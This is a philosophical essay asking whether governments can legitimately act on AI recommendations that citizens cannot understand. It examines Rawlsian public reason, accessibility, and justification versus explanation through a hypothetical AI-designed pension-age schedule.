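# Public reason and the legitimacy of acting on AI recommendations citizens cannot understand

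## Legitimacy, public reason and advice that cannot be explained

Public reason is the set of reasons and ways of reasoning that citizens who disagree about religion and morals can still accept as a basis for law. Many liberal philosophers, most influentially the American John Rawls (1921–2002), hold that a government may use its power over people only if it can justify that use in these terms. Governments now take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of that advice may rest on reasoning that no citizen, and perhaps no official, can follow. It is not obvious that a government can legitimately act on such advice.

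Suppose a country has a single retirement age, and its pensions ministry asks an AI system to design a better policy. The system recommends different ages for 40 occupations and forecasts that old-age poverty will fall from 12% to 9% at no extra cost. As most people would expect, roofers would retire earlier, at 62, than tax lawyers, at 70. But tram drivers would retire two years later than bus drivers, and nobody at the ministry knows why. No short account of the system's reasoning is both faithful and understandable. The system can produce a clear one-page summary about physical strain and life expectancy, but anyone who calculates the ages from it gets different ones. The exact ages can be derived from a complete record of the computation, which nobody can make sense of.

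Little of this requires technology beyond that of December 2026. AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. AI has also improved at forecasting, which the ministry depends on. AFP's "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future" (October 2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Pension forecasts differ from proofs, which a computer can check line by line no matter who or what found them. A ministry that cannot follow the reasoning behind a poverty forecast has to judge the forecaster instead, or wait some years to see how many people are poor.

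### Legitimacy, authority and what people believe

Legitimacy is the moral standing that makes it permissible for an institution to impose its decisions. The ministry needs it to withhold a tax lawyer's pension until she is 70 over her objection. Otherwise the ministry is merely using force, even if the schedule is well designed. Legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice, at least for Rawls, who thought that institutions could be legitimate and still unjust (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). The lawyer can consistently think the schedule unfair to lawyers and accept that the ministry may impose it.

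Perceived legitimacy is only people's belief that an institution has this standing. The sociologist Max Weber built his account of political order on such beliefs, and social scientists often use "legitimacy" in his sense. A poll showing that 80% of citizens were happy with the new retirement ages would establish only perceived legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that belief and reality are especially likely to diverge where computers make decisions, because people stop questioning systems they deal with every day, automated results look objective, and companies keep the details to themselves. They still find the concept of perceived legitimacy useful, since institutions that depend on public support will change their conduct to keep it.

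Authority is the right to make binding decisions for others, which is different from knowing best what to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004) draws the same distinction between theoretical and practical authority. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, gives people reasons to believe something, while a practical authority, such as a legislature setting a speed limit, gives them reasons to act. The pension system is at most a theoretical authority. Its forecast may be an excellent reason to believe that poverty will fall to 9%, but accuracy alone does not oblige a tax lawyer to work until 70. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a person with a fine investment record who may know far better than a spendthrift friend what he should do with his money, but who has no right to run his finances.

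A ministry can have authority and still act illegitimately. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) divides the moral questions about power into what it is for, how its holders use it, and who holds it. He uses "legitimacy" only for the question of how power is used, which is narrower than the ordinary sense. Suppose parliament has empowered the ministry to set retirement ages, so the ministry has authority. If it then applies its schedule of ages in secret and hears no appeals, it acts illegitimately even though parliament empowered it. A consulting firm that sent out the same schedule would lack authority, even if it held fair and careful hearings for everyone affected.

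### Rawls's route to public reason

Rawls set out his mature view in *Political Liberalism* (1993), starting from the fact that people who are free to think and speak as they like arrive at different religions, moral outlooks and philosophies, and go on differing. He called these outlooks comprehensive doctrines. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he described the resulting "reasonable pluralism" as the normal product of free institutions, which means that a government cannot wait for it to end.

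Better arguments will not end the disagreement either, because of what Rawls called the burdens of judgment, the ordinary hazards of reasoning that lead intelligent people of good will to different conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Reason* lists his six burdens, all of which apply to the pension case. The evidence on how jobs wear people out is complex and conflicting. Citizens who agree on what matters will still weigh it differently, with one person giving more weight to a three-point fall in poverty and another to equal treatment of all workers. "Arduous work" is a vague concept with many hard cases. A roofer and an accountant will interpret the same evidence differently because they have led different lives. Serious considerations on both sides make an overall verdict difficult. And a pension scheme can serve only some of the values that people would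 like it to serve.

A reasonable citizen, in Rawls's sense, offers others fair terms of cooperation and accepts that sincere people will disagree on deep questions. She will not use the state to force her comprehensive doctrine on fellow citizens when she can point to no mistake they have made.

Yet the state must have some law or other, and it enforces its laws. In a democracy this coercive power belongs to the citizens as a body, so a pension law is something that citizens impose on one another. Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy states when they may do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *John Rawls* reports that he considered political power fully proper only under a constitution whose essentials one can reasonably expect every free and equal citizen to support, judging by "principles and ideals acceptable to their common human reason". The principle does not require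 actual consent, so a citizen who wants to exploit the others has no veto. Nor is a belief's truth enough to justify a law, so a government that happened to be right about the one true religion could not cite that religion to justify one.

In the 1997 essay, Rawls applied the test to particular statutes as well as constitutions, so it can cover a pension schedule. Officials must sincerely believe that the reasons they would give are sufficient, and must reasonably think that other citizens might also reasonably accept them. It is not enough for citizens to understand the reasons. Rawls remarked that Servetus, the theologian whom Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him. With the pension schedule, nobody can even tell citizens what the reason is, so they can hardly judge whether it is acceptable. Theorists dispute how much understanding a public reason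 requires, and in particular whether others must be able to assess it by shared standards (an accessible reason) or need only see why it counts as a reason for the person who holds it (an intelligible one).

The principle imposes a personal obligation, the duty of civility. Judges, legislators, ministers and candidates for office must explain their positions on fundamental questions in terms of political values that other citizens could share. Ordinary citizens fulfil the duty by thinking as if they were legislators and by rejecting politicians who violate it. The duty is moral, not legal, because a legal duty would conflict with freedom of speech. In the pension case, it falls on the minister. Citing the system's recommendation fulfils her duty only if "the system recommends it" is itself a reason that other citizens could reasonably accept.

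Rawls's defenders might exempt the schedule as minor legislation, but this looks like a weak defence for the ministry. Rawls required public reasons only for constitutional essentials and "matters of basic justice", and Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that public reason can do much beyond these. Designing an automated decision system means settling detailed questions on which reasonable people will disagree, such as how many wrongful detentions to accept in exchange for fewer crimes. The choice between 62 and 63 for roofers is surely another such question. But Rawls never needed everyone to reach the same answer. He held that when all sides argue in public reason, the law that the majority enacts is legitimate even for those who think another law more reasonable. The schedule as a whole also shifts income among millions of old people, and he counted the principles for distributing income and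 wealth among the matters of basic justice. He even used a gradual rise in the retirement age as an example of a sensible reform that politicians cannot carry out without an informed public.

### Whether an AI forecast counts as uncontroversial science

Citizens need facts as well as political values to choose a pension policy, so Rawls added "guidelines of inquiry", meaning rules of evidence and reasoning for public debate. Under these guidelines, citizens may rely on "plain truths now widely accepted, or available, to citizens generally", and on the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial. They may not rely on elaborate economic theories of general equilibrium (models of how all the markets in an economy settle together) if economists dispute them. A forecast of how 40 different retirement ages would affect poverty closely resembles such theories.

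The guideline is hard to apply because, as Jønch-Clausen and Kappel (2016) point out in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason*, Rawls never explained when science counts as uncontroversial or why it deserves its privileged place. The ministry could say that its method is uncontroversial because statisticians everywhere fit models to past data and test them on held-back data. But no science has a settled view on tram drivers, and no scientist can retrace the steps that produced the age given for them. Rawls's wording doesn't indicate whether a respectable method is enough to make such a conclusion uncontroversial.

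Most citizens cannot follow climate science either, and few liberals think that this makes climate policy illegitimate. Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012) gives a good explanation. Citizens need not assess complex science directly, provided that they can reliably judge whether trustworthy experts agree. This works because the experts have worked through the reasoning themselves, and some of them were motivated to look for mistakes. Experts who examined the pension system's data and past forecasts might all agree that it is reliable, but they could not agree that the reasons behind the schedule are good, since they would not know what those reasons were. Anderson's argument thus gives citizens grounds to trust the forecast only if a consensus on reliability can substitute for a consensus on reasons.

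### Opacity and incomprehensibility

It matters why citizens cannot understand the reasoning, because some of the causes have remedies. A decision system is opaque to an audience when secrecy, lack of expertise or lack of tools prevents that audience from understanding how it works. Opacity therefore depends on the audience, and an explanation that satisfies a statistician may be useless to a tram driver.

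Lazar traces the opacity of computer systems to three sources. The first is secrecy. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend, belongs to a company that keeps its workings secret, and OpenAI would not say what data it had used to train GPT-4. The second is complexity. Even a fully public system may have so many layers (training data, successive rounds of training, filters, the software around the model) that no individual understands the whole, and any of them might account for a given result. The third is that the models themselves are inscrutable. Machine learning produces a model by extracting patterns from data, and the largest models encode billions or even trillions of relations among variables.

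Such models also lack the regularities that people rely on to understand a rule. If civil servants had written the pension rules, each extra year of night shifts would presumably lower a worker's retirement age by a fixed amount, or at least never raise it. A learned model might lower the age with each of the first nine years, raise it with the tenth and change it sharply with the eleventh. There might be a good reason for this in the data, but nobody could guess it from the pattern.

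Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, distinguishes opacity from the deeper problem of incomprehensibility. For Rost, opacity is an engineering problem in which people lack the tools to interpret a system, though research may supply them. A system is incomprehensible if people could not follow its reasoning even with full access to it. COMPAS is opaque but not incomprehensible, because it is a fairly simple statistical model and a claim of trade secrecy kept defendants from seeing how it worked.

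Of secrecy, complexity and incomprehensibility, only incomprehensibility would survive perfect disclosure and perfect tools. Suppose the pensions ministry ends secrecy by publishing the code, the data and the model. It hires a thousand auditors, who divide the layers among themselves and map every one, so complexity no longer defeats them as a group. It then acquires a flawless interpretability tool that translates everything going on inside the model into correct plain language. (According to Rost, real methods can so far extract individual features from a large model but do not explain its decisions.) If the retirement ages depend on thirty considerations, citizens can now read them and argue about them. But if the ages depend on two million, each of which alters the weight of many others, the tool prints two million true sentences, and someone who read them all would still not see why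 roofers retire at 62. Disclosure lets more people inspect the model and tools help them do it, but neither increases how much a person can hold in mind at once. A ten-sentence summary would leave out the interactions that determined the age.

Rost compares this with a judge's 200-page opinion, which is difficult to read but which a diligent citizen can follow, because judge and citizen think in broadly the same way. Rost also argues that we should expect a superintelligent adviser to be incomprehensible, since a system whose advantage comes from operations humans cannot perform would lose that advantage if it had to reason within human limits.

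That argument applies only partly to the pension system. A system may outperform the ministry simply because it has gone through more data, and its schedule, though hard to discover, may have a short and convincing rationale that is easy to follow. Lazar's inscrutable models also fall on both sides of Rost's line, since better tools will explain some of them but may not explain others, and an official in 2026 has no sure way to tell which kind she is using. The invented system is incomprehensible by stipulation, which makes it the harder case for public reason. Critics of a merely opaque system can demand disclosure or better tools and withhold judgment until they get them, but those who object to the pension schedule can ask only for a simpler system, which might leave more old people poor.

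### Adviser, default and decision-maker

How much the ministry has to answer for also depends on what it lets the system do. If the system is an adviser, it produces one schedule and civil servants draft others, then the minister chooses among them and parliament debates her choice. If the system sets the default, its ages take effect unless an official objects, and officials object to perhaps one age in 200. If the system is the decision-maker, a statute gives legal force to whatever ages it computes each January, without anyone's signature.

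Courts have already tried to separate advising from deciding. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing, provided the scores came with warnings about the tool's limits and did not determine the sentence. Rost thinks judges can maintain this distinction while the gap in ability between the tool and its user is modest, because a judge can still form her own view. Rost leaves open whether they could maintain it if the gap were very wide.

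The pension case suggests how an AI system's advice might become the default over a few years without any change in the law. A deputy minister suspects that the pension age the system recommends for tram drivers is wrong. To overrule the system, she needs a reason to think it has erred, but she cannot read its reasoning to look for one. If she overrules it and poverty rises, the newspapers will name her, whereas nobody will question her for signing. A low rate of overruling does not prove that the advice has become the default, because officials would also seldom overrule good advice. A better test is whether they could defend the schedule, or their rejection of it, in their own words.

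The minister still has a duty of civility when the system only advises her, because she must tell parliament why tram drivers have to work longer than bus drivers. She could say that the system's forecasts have come true before, or she could offer reasons of her own that played no part in producing the schedule. With her own reasons, she would be trying to justify the retirement ages without explaining how the system arrived at them.

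## How well citizens must understand a public reason

Suppose the minister tells parliament that tram drivers must work two years longer than bus drivers because the system recommends it and its past forecasts came true. Philosophers who agree that laws need public reasons disagree about whether she has given one. They disagree largely about what citizens must share. The philosopher Kevin Vallier separates reasons, which are considerations in favour of doing something, from evaluative standards, which are the norms people use to decide whether someone is justified in holding a reason, such as moral principles, factual beliefs and rules of evidence. Citizens might share both reasons and standards, standards alone, or neither.

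### Shareable, accessible and intelligible reasons

Vallier's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Public Justification*, defines a test for each case. A is the citizen who offers the reason.

- A's reason is shareable if members of the public regard it as justified for every one of them, including A, by common standards.
- A's reason is accessible if they all regard it as justified for A by common standards, whether or not they hold it themselves.
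- A's reason is intelligible if they regard it as justified for A by A's own standards.

A citizen who says that nobody should have to carry tiles up a ladder at 68 probably offers a shareable reason, since almost anyone would count it as a reason too. An economist who argues that early retirement for roofers saves money on disability benefits offers an accessible reason. Other economists may reject her argument, but they judge it by the same rules of evidence. A believer whose faith reserves the last seventh of life for prayer has an intelligible reason to let roofers retire early if roofers tend to die young. Unbelievers can see that the reason follows from her faith, though they share neither the reason nor the standards behind it.

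A citizen can be justified in holding a reason and still be wrong. On Vallier's account, she only has to avoid gross errors of reasoning. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* (Badano and Bonotti 2019) suggests examples such as overlooking a counterexample to one's generalisation or almost ignoring an important value.

One of two candidates for the reason behind the pension schedule is the system's internal process, which involves two million interacting considerations. This fails all three tests, even intelligibility, which is the easiest. An intelligible reason has to be somebody's reason, and no minister or citizen holds those two million considerations as her own.

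The other candidate is the minister's reason, that a system with a good record recommends these ages. This reason is clearly intelligible, since anyone can see why a person who values accurate forecasts would rely on a good forecaster. It is almost certainly not shareable, because some thoughtful tram drivers will deny that a forecaster's record gives them any reason to work longer. But most pension laws that people write would fail that test too. Badano and Bonotti agree with Vallier that shareability leaves governments with hardly any usable reasons, since the burdens of judgment divide even well-informed people of good will. It is much harder to say whether the minister's reason is accessible, because that depends on whether citizens share standards for judging a forecaster whose reasoning they cannot follow.

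All three tests apply to somewhat idealised citizens, because otherwise anyone could block a law out of laziness or confusion. But citizens with perfect reasoning and complete information could read all two million considerations and see why roofers retire at 62, so no AI system would be incomprehensible to the relevant public. This looks like a cheat, and several theorists reject idealisation of that kind on general grounds. The philosopher Gerald Gaus credits citizens only with the beliefs they would reach after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public reason. Vallier points out that it would be odd to ascribe reasons to Newton on the basis of Einstein's physics. It would be at least as odd to ascribe to a tram driver reasons that no human could ever grasp.

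### Consensus and convergence

Consensus theorists hold that citizens must share the reasons that justify a law. In the strictest version, which the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas seems to endorse, everyone must accept the law for the same reasons. Jonathan Quong, a leading defender of Rawls's approach, allows citizens to favour a law on different grounds, provided that all of them could accept each ground as valid. In *Public reason, non-public reasons, and the accessibility requirement*, Tyndal (2020) describes Quong's model as combining an accessibility requirement with a rule that only public reasons count.

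On Quong's view, one citizen could support the pension schedule because it reduces poverty and another because it compensates people for hard physical work. Everyone can recognise both values. The system's recommendation is at best evidence that the schedule serves one of these values, not a further value itself. The minister can name poverty reduction as a value and cite the forecast as evidence that the schedule serves it, but she can't say which value is at stake in the gap between tram and bus drivers.

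Convergence theorists, including Gaus and Vallier, think a coercive law is justified if each member of the public has sufficient reason of her own to endorse it, even if citizens have no justifying reason in common. Vallier compares this to trade, where someone with apples and someone with bananas can both gain from a swap even if each finds the other's tastes baffling or knows nothing about them.

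This seems to allow for AI advice. A roofer may endorse the pension schedule because he wants to stop at 62, a statistician because the forecasts did well in tests, and a Christian because her faith puts the poor first. None of them needs to know how the system arrived at 62. Gaus goes further and allows that rules that evolved without a designer can be publicly justified, so long as everyone has reason to accept them. If so, a mysterious origin alone does not disqualify a rule. The pension schedule is somewhat harder to justify than an evolved rule, though, because people have had time to live with an evolved rule and change it, while the schedule takes effect next January.

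Convergence still requires every citizen to have a sufficient reason for the law, which means that something favours the law by her own standards and nothing defeats it. A tram driver who cares about poverty might accept two more years of work if they helped the poor. But nobody can tell her what the two years are for, or rule out that they come from a mistake in the data. Intelligible reasons can also count against a law. A citizen whose religion forbids her to submit to the judgment of machines has an intelligible objection, which may defeat the schedule for her. Convergence therefore makes it easier to find support for AI advice, but it also makes objections harder to dismiss. Its critics have long complained that it lets citizens defeat most laws with such objections.

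Much also depends on what counts as one law. Gaus would justify a smoking ban and a corn subsidy separately because they hardly affect each other. The 40 retirement ages are linked, since later retirement in some occupations pays for earlier retirement in others. So the tram driver probably needs a reason to endorse the whole schedule, not her own retirement age, and she may well have one if the old law was bad enough. That helps the ministry, but if someone proposed the same schedule with tram and bus drivers treated alike, she would have an obvious reason to prefer it, and the minister could not explain why it was worse.

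Quong objects that convergence relies on a disputed philosophical claim, that the same consideration can justify a law for one person but not for another. Other critics worry about mutual assurance, since citizens who never see one another's reasons cannot tell who is committed to fair terms and who merely tolerates the law. Kugelberg (2021) tries to combine the two approaches, counting a reason as public if it is accessible either by standards that everyone shares or by each citizen's private standards. The pension forecast might qualify if statisticians trusted it for its error rate and roofers trusted it because their union had checked it, but only if every other citizen also had grounds for trusting it.

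### "The system says so" and "scripture says so"

Defenders of accessibility wanted, among other things, to keep appeals to revelation from justifying laws. A legislator who would ban Sunday work because scripture forbids it reasons roughly that scripture is reliable and supports the ban, so there is good reason for the ban. The minister's argument for the pension schedule has the same form. If the argument from scripture is inaccessible, the minister's argument can be accessible only if it has some feature that the argument from scripture lacks.

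The feature that scripture lacks cannot be that people understand it. A commandment against Sunday work is easy to understand, and an atheist can read the many books believers have written on the reasons for it. The pension system offers no comparable explanation. If accessibility depended on being able to follow the reasoning, scripture would be more accessible than the system.

Vallier thinks that accessibility does not exclude scripture. He points to natural theology, which argues for claims about God from reason alone. Some of its arguments aim to show that the Bible or the Pope is a reliable source. Reasonable people cannot dismiss these arguments out of hand, so Vallier concludes that they are accessible, and that testimony from the Bible is accessible too.

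Badano and Bonotti reply that citizens must share standards of evaluation and also agree on which subjects those standards apply to. Kant, for example, constantly analysed concepts but denied that doing so could prove anything about God. Kierkegaard, a devout Christian, thought that no standard of reasoning could bring anyone closer to proving God's existence. Natural theologians therefore use standards that many other people reject for questions about God, even if they accept them for other subjects.

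This condition gives a plausible answer to the comparison. The minister's forecast concerns how many old people will be poor, and almost nobody denies that one can find this out by counting. If the system forecasts 9% and the figure turns out to be 14%, its admirers and its critics will both have to call that a miss. No such count could settle a dispute between a believer and an atheist over whether scripture is reliable about God's will. So the difference lies in shared ways of testing the source, not in understanding it. (How much a good record can justify is a further matter, and a forecast about old-age poverty may take decades to test.)

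But the answer covers only the schedule's poverty forecast. The schedule also trades the interests of tram drivers against those of roofers, lawyers and the poor, and no count of poor pensioners could show that this balance is right. If the minister says that the trade-off must be fair because the system chose it, she is in much the same position as the legislator who relies on scripture. She can accept the system's forecast on grounds that citizens share, but she needs to defend the trade-off herself.

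### Whether "accessible to experts" is enough

Well before AI systems gave policy advice, theorists were asking whether science that most citizens cannot check can supply public reasons. Jønch-Clausen and Kappel concluded in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* that Rawls could not justify the special place he gave to uncontroversial science. Part of the difficulty, on their reading, is that citizens must be able to know and accept the basic principles of their society, so the supporting facts and reasoning cannot be "highly speculative, tremendously elaborate or complex". That would exclude the pension forecast and much of economics and epidemiology.

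Badano and Bonotti argue that scientific reasons need only be accessible in principle. People specialise because life is short, but a history teacher with normal abilities could have studied climate science instead and learned to recognise a climatologist's gross errors. She would only have needed the ability to follow other people's research, not to do original research herself. The argument assumes some continuity between science and common sense, which Bellolio (2019), in *Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism*, regards as crucial to any case for science as public reason. Bellolio takes this idea from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who placed scientific and everyday reasoning on one continuum. On this view, a roofer who notices that his colleagues' knees give out at 55 is reasoning in the same way as an epidemiologist who tracks 10,000 pairs of knees, though less carefully.

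So Badano and Bonotti think it is enough for a reason to be accessible to experts, but only because ordinary citizens could have learned to follow the experts. They could not have learned to follow the reasoning of an incomprehensible system, because no degree course would have enabled the history teacher to follow two million interacting considerations.

A pensions economist knows the subject but cannot say why the system chose the ages in the pension schedule. An engineer who built the system knows how it was trained but cannot explain its choices about pensions or trams. A statistician who has compared hundreds of its forecasts with what happened knows how often it is wrong, and by how much. She is an expert on the schedule in the relevant sense, because the history teacher could have learned her methods. Her findings on reliability are therefore accessible in principle, even though the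 reasoning behind the schedule is not.

That leaves open whether reliability alone can support a forecast by standards citizens share. Badano and Bonotti take the shared standards of science from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who held that a good theory is accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful. The pension system may be very accurate, but it does badly on simplicity, which for Kuhn meant bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise seem confused. Badano and Bonotti would not exclude the forecast for that reason alone, because they allow scientists to weigh the five criteria differently. They discuss medical researchers who disagree about whether evidence of physiological mechanisms should count alongside statistics from randomised trials, and regard the reasons on both sides as accessible. By the same logic, a forecast with no known mechanism could be accessible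 but controversial.

Ward and Creel, in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, also defend accessibility, but their version is less favourable to the ministry. They think Kuhn's virtues are too general to show what supports a particular claim, so they look to more specific rules, such as studying a population through a random sample where possible. In their main example, a drug helps rodents with a version of Parkinson's disease. Some researchers refuse to say a drug works until they know its mechanism, and others think this too strict. If the researchers share no standard that would support the claim "the drug slows Parkinson's disease", that claim is not accessible, but the more cautious claim that it slows the disease in rodents by four to six weeks can be accessible.

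The same treatment seems right for the pension forecast, since standards as loose as Kuhn's would admit almost any method with a decent record. "The schedule will cut poverty to 9%" relies on a disputed rule, that one may trust a forecast without knowing why it should be true. The minister can avoid that rule by saying instead, "In tests on 20 past reforms, the system's poverty forecasts were within one point 17 times." She can say this honestly, but she still has to rely on the disputed rule when she uses the test results to justify a law that binds tram drivers. Ward and Creel notice a similar problem in other uses of hedging, where scientists who qualify a claim until it is virtually certain may leave policymakers with nothing they can use.

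A rival approach relies on agreement among experts. Kappel (2021), in *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection*, counts a factual claim as part of public reason if and only if experts in well-functioning scientific institutions agree on it. Ward and Creel object that governments were right to adopt some COVID-19 measures before scientists agreed that the measures worked, and that the tobacco industry delayed agreement that smoking causes cancer by paying researchers to spread doubt. Industry money can also produce agreement too early. Kappel can reply that institutions under such influence aren't functioning well. By that standard, agreement among employees of the pension system's developer should count for little. Outside statisticians need enough access to test the system, and some of them should want to prove it wrong.

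### Which decisions need public reasons

Rawls required public reasons only for constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. On other questions, he let citizens and legislators vote according to their religion or philosophy. Stone and Mittelstadt trace this limit to his view that public reasons should be complete, meaning that they should be enough to answer most of the questions people apply them to. Completeness is easier to achieve on questions such as voting rights than on questions such as bus timetables.

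Quong would apply public reason, whenever possible, to all political decisions in which citizens exercise coercive power over one another. Ward and Creel agree. If the point of public reason is to treat people as equals despite their disagreements, they see no reason to limit it to fundamental questions. They accept that public reasons will sometimes fail to settle an issue, but they think it is premature to give up on finding them.

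| Decision on which an AI system advises | Rawls | Quong |
|---|---|---|
| Who may vote | Covered | Covered |
| Retirement ages for 40 occupations | Probably covered, because they redistribute income | Covered |
| Emissions limits for cars | Usually not covered | Covered |
| Vaccinations that children must have | Usually not covered | Covered |

Neither view covers decisions that coerce nobody. For example, a government might ask an AI system how to spend the profits of a state lottery. Quong himself has argued that such cases count against basing public reason on coercion alone.

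Rawls's boundary is also hard to draw. The legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt doubted that anyone could draw it coherently, since almost everything a government does affects people's rights or resources at least indirectly. Emissions limits, for example, make cars more expensive, which matters most to people who can barely afford one. AI systems may blur the boundary further. Stone and Mittelstadt cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that some of these systems belong to the basic structure of society because they now shape major institutions so deeply. If one system advised on taxes, benefits, parole and school places, Rawls's requirement could apply to the system as a whole, even if each recommendation were minor.

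A parallel question is who owes the reasons. Rawls's duty of civility does not bind scientists doing research. Badano (2025), in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries of the Political Forum*, argues that scientists enter the political forum when they advise policymakers and must then reason publicly, like everyone else in it. If that argument extends to engineers, those who decided how heavily the pension system should weigh poverty against equal treatment would owe citizens a public reason for their choice, as the minister does for hers.

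## Justifying a decision without explaining how it was reached

Nobody can tell a tram driver how the pension system arrived at her retirement age, but someone might still be able to show her that the age is right. Explaining a decision and justifying it call for different kinds of reason. A motivating reason leads somebody to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moves anybody. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who suspects he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the blood service will test it and tell him the result. His motive explains why he donated but does not justify it, since he put other patients at risk when he could have asked his doctor for a test.

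To explain a decision is to report what actually led to it, including, when a person made it, her motivating reasons (the reasons she acted on). Justifying the decision requires only normative reasons, which are reasons that count in favor of it. The minister might therefore hope to justify the pension schedule without explaining how it was reached.

### The case for settling for a justification

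Babic and his co-authors think that people who demand explanations from AI systems are usually asking for the wrong thing. Part of their argument is about the tools meant to supply these explanations. Suppose a bank uses a complex model to refuse Steve a loan. A tool called LIME then builds a much simpler model that gives the same result for Steve, and reports which factors matter in the simple model, such as his income and debts. For another applicant, Stacey, it would build a simple model with different weights, because a straight line can closely match a curve near one point but not along its whole length. Steve therefore learns how a model the bank didn't use would reach the same result. That doesn't tell him what led to the refusal, and it isn't a good normative reason for it either, because fitting a simple model to a complex one doesn't reliably track what is fair.

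They also deny that trust depends on understanding. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain, and patients trust it because they trust the institutions that test and approve drugs. Understanding can even destroy trust. A simple, transparent rule for ranking kidney patients could weigh all the proper factors but cut a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone could understand this rule, and understanding it would lead them to distrust it.

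Babic and colleagues argue that a patient near the bottom of the kidney queue, whom they call Tom, should ask whether his place is defensible. The answer depends on how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he would live with it. His race should play no part. They would leave this moral reasoning to people rather than a machine. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. This is far from settled, even in medicine, where the case for it is probably strongest. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of 34 publications, found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable.

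However, some justifications depend on how the decision was reached, as one of their own examples shows. Tom is one of 50 young, healthy Black patients, all of whom the system has placed behind 50 older White patients in poor health. They write that it is hard to see how anyone could justify this queue, but that it might be fair if a coin flip had determined each patient's place. That defence works only if coin flips really produced the queue, so Tom cannot accept or reject it until someone knows how the places were assigned.

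The comparison that Babic and his co-authors draw with appeal courts also helps the ministry less than it seems to. An American appeal judge asks whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound, not whether something else, such as a bias toward prosecutors, really moved the trial judge. But the trial judge's reasons lead to her verdict, while the pension system's one-page summary leads to different retirement ages from the ones in the schedule. An appeal judge would presumably send the decision back. Babic and his co-authors also concede that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, so sufficiently bad motives do count.

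### What a mere justification leaves out

Lazar distinguishes three things a government might offer its citizens. An explanation is an account of how and why an act occurred. A mere justification is an account of why the act was permissible or impermissible. A justifying explanation covers both. If the minister says that driving a tram is easier on the back than driving a bus, she offers a mere justification for the two extra years. If she also shows that the ministry compared back injuries and set the ages accordingly, she offers a justifying explanation.

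In Lazar's view, a mere justification shows only that power served a good purpose, not that officials used it properly or had the right to use it. Suppose most tram drivers are recent immigrants, and the system gave them a later retirement age because its data showed that immigrants rarely appeal. Officials who don't know this look for a reason and find the one about backs. Everything they tell parliament could be true, but the tram drivers would still be working longer because immigrants rarely appeal.

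Babic and his co-authors could agree that this is wrong, since they allow a justification to draw on the process as well as the outcome. Their view is therefore closer to Lazar's than their rejection of explanations suggests. They are surely right that a tram driver does not need to know the whole computation, but she does need to know enough about the process to rule out reasons that would undermine the justification. With an incomprehensible system, it is unclear how anyone could find out whether such reasons played a part.

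Lazar also argues that governments should not owe citizens only explanations that justify decisions, because citizens need explanations even when a decision has no justification, and perhaps need them most then. Australia's "Robodebt" system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. A court case revealed that the system had estimated people's earnings by averaging their income, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied. The government had no good justification to give, but an explanation showed what had gone wrong.

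### Looking for independent reasons

Suppose the minister receives the pension schedule in March and gives her officials until December to find reasons for it that do not depend on trusting the system. They might be able to justify all of the schedule, part of it, or none of it.

The officials can give reasons for the schedule as a whole. They find hospital records showing that bus drivers injure their backs far more often than tram drivers, and comparable evidence for the other occupations. A spreadsheet that any economist can check puts old-age poverty under the schedule at about 9%. The evidence would support a gap of anywhere from one to three years between tram and bus drivers, not just the two years in the schedule. That imprecision seems acceptable, because lawmakers who set a speed limit of 50 also cannot say why it should not be 48.

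Nobody knows whether back injuries had anything to do with the system's recommendation. But a normative reason becomes a motivating reason when somebody acts on it. If the minister adopts the schedule because of the evidence her officials found, she can truthfully explain her own decision even though she cannot explain the advice that prompted it, and this may be all that matters. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that people must be able to explain the final decision, which they can sometimes do without referring to the AI system at all. The minister can test her own sincerity by asking whether she would have dropped the schedule if her officials had found no evidence for it. If she would have adopted it anyway, the hospital records did not motivate her decision.

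The system was still useful, because checking a proposal is often easier than thinking of it. Similarly, Babic and his co-authors point out that law schools might agree to admit students on college grades and test scores alone but still need a computer to find the best way to combine them.

Buijsman doubts, though, that people check AI systems well when their main job is to approve the output. He describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Those whose system was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time, apparently because they made less effort. Pension officials may likewise check less carefully for flaws as their system's reputation grows. Buijsman would avoid systems whose output closely resembles the final decision, and a finished schedule of retirement ages resembles it about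 as closely as possible. A system that only estimated how many roofers can still climb a ladder at 64 would leave the officials more to think about.

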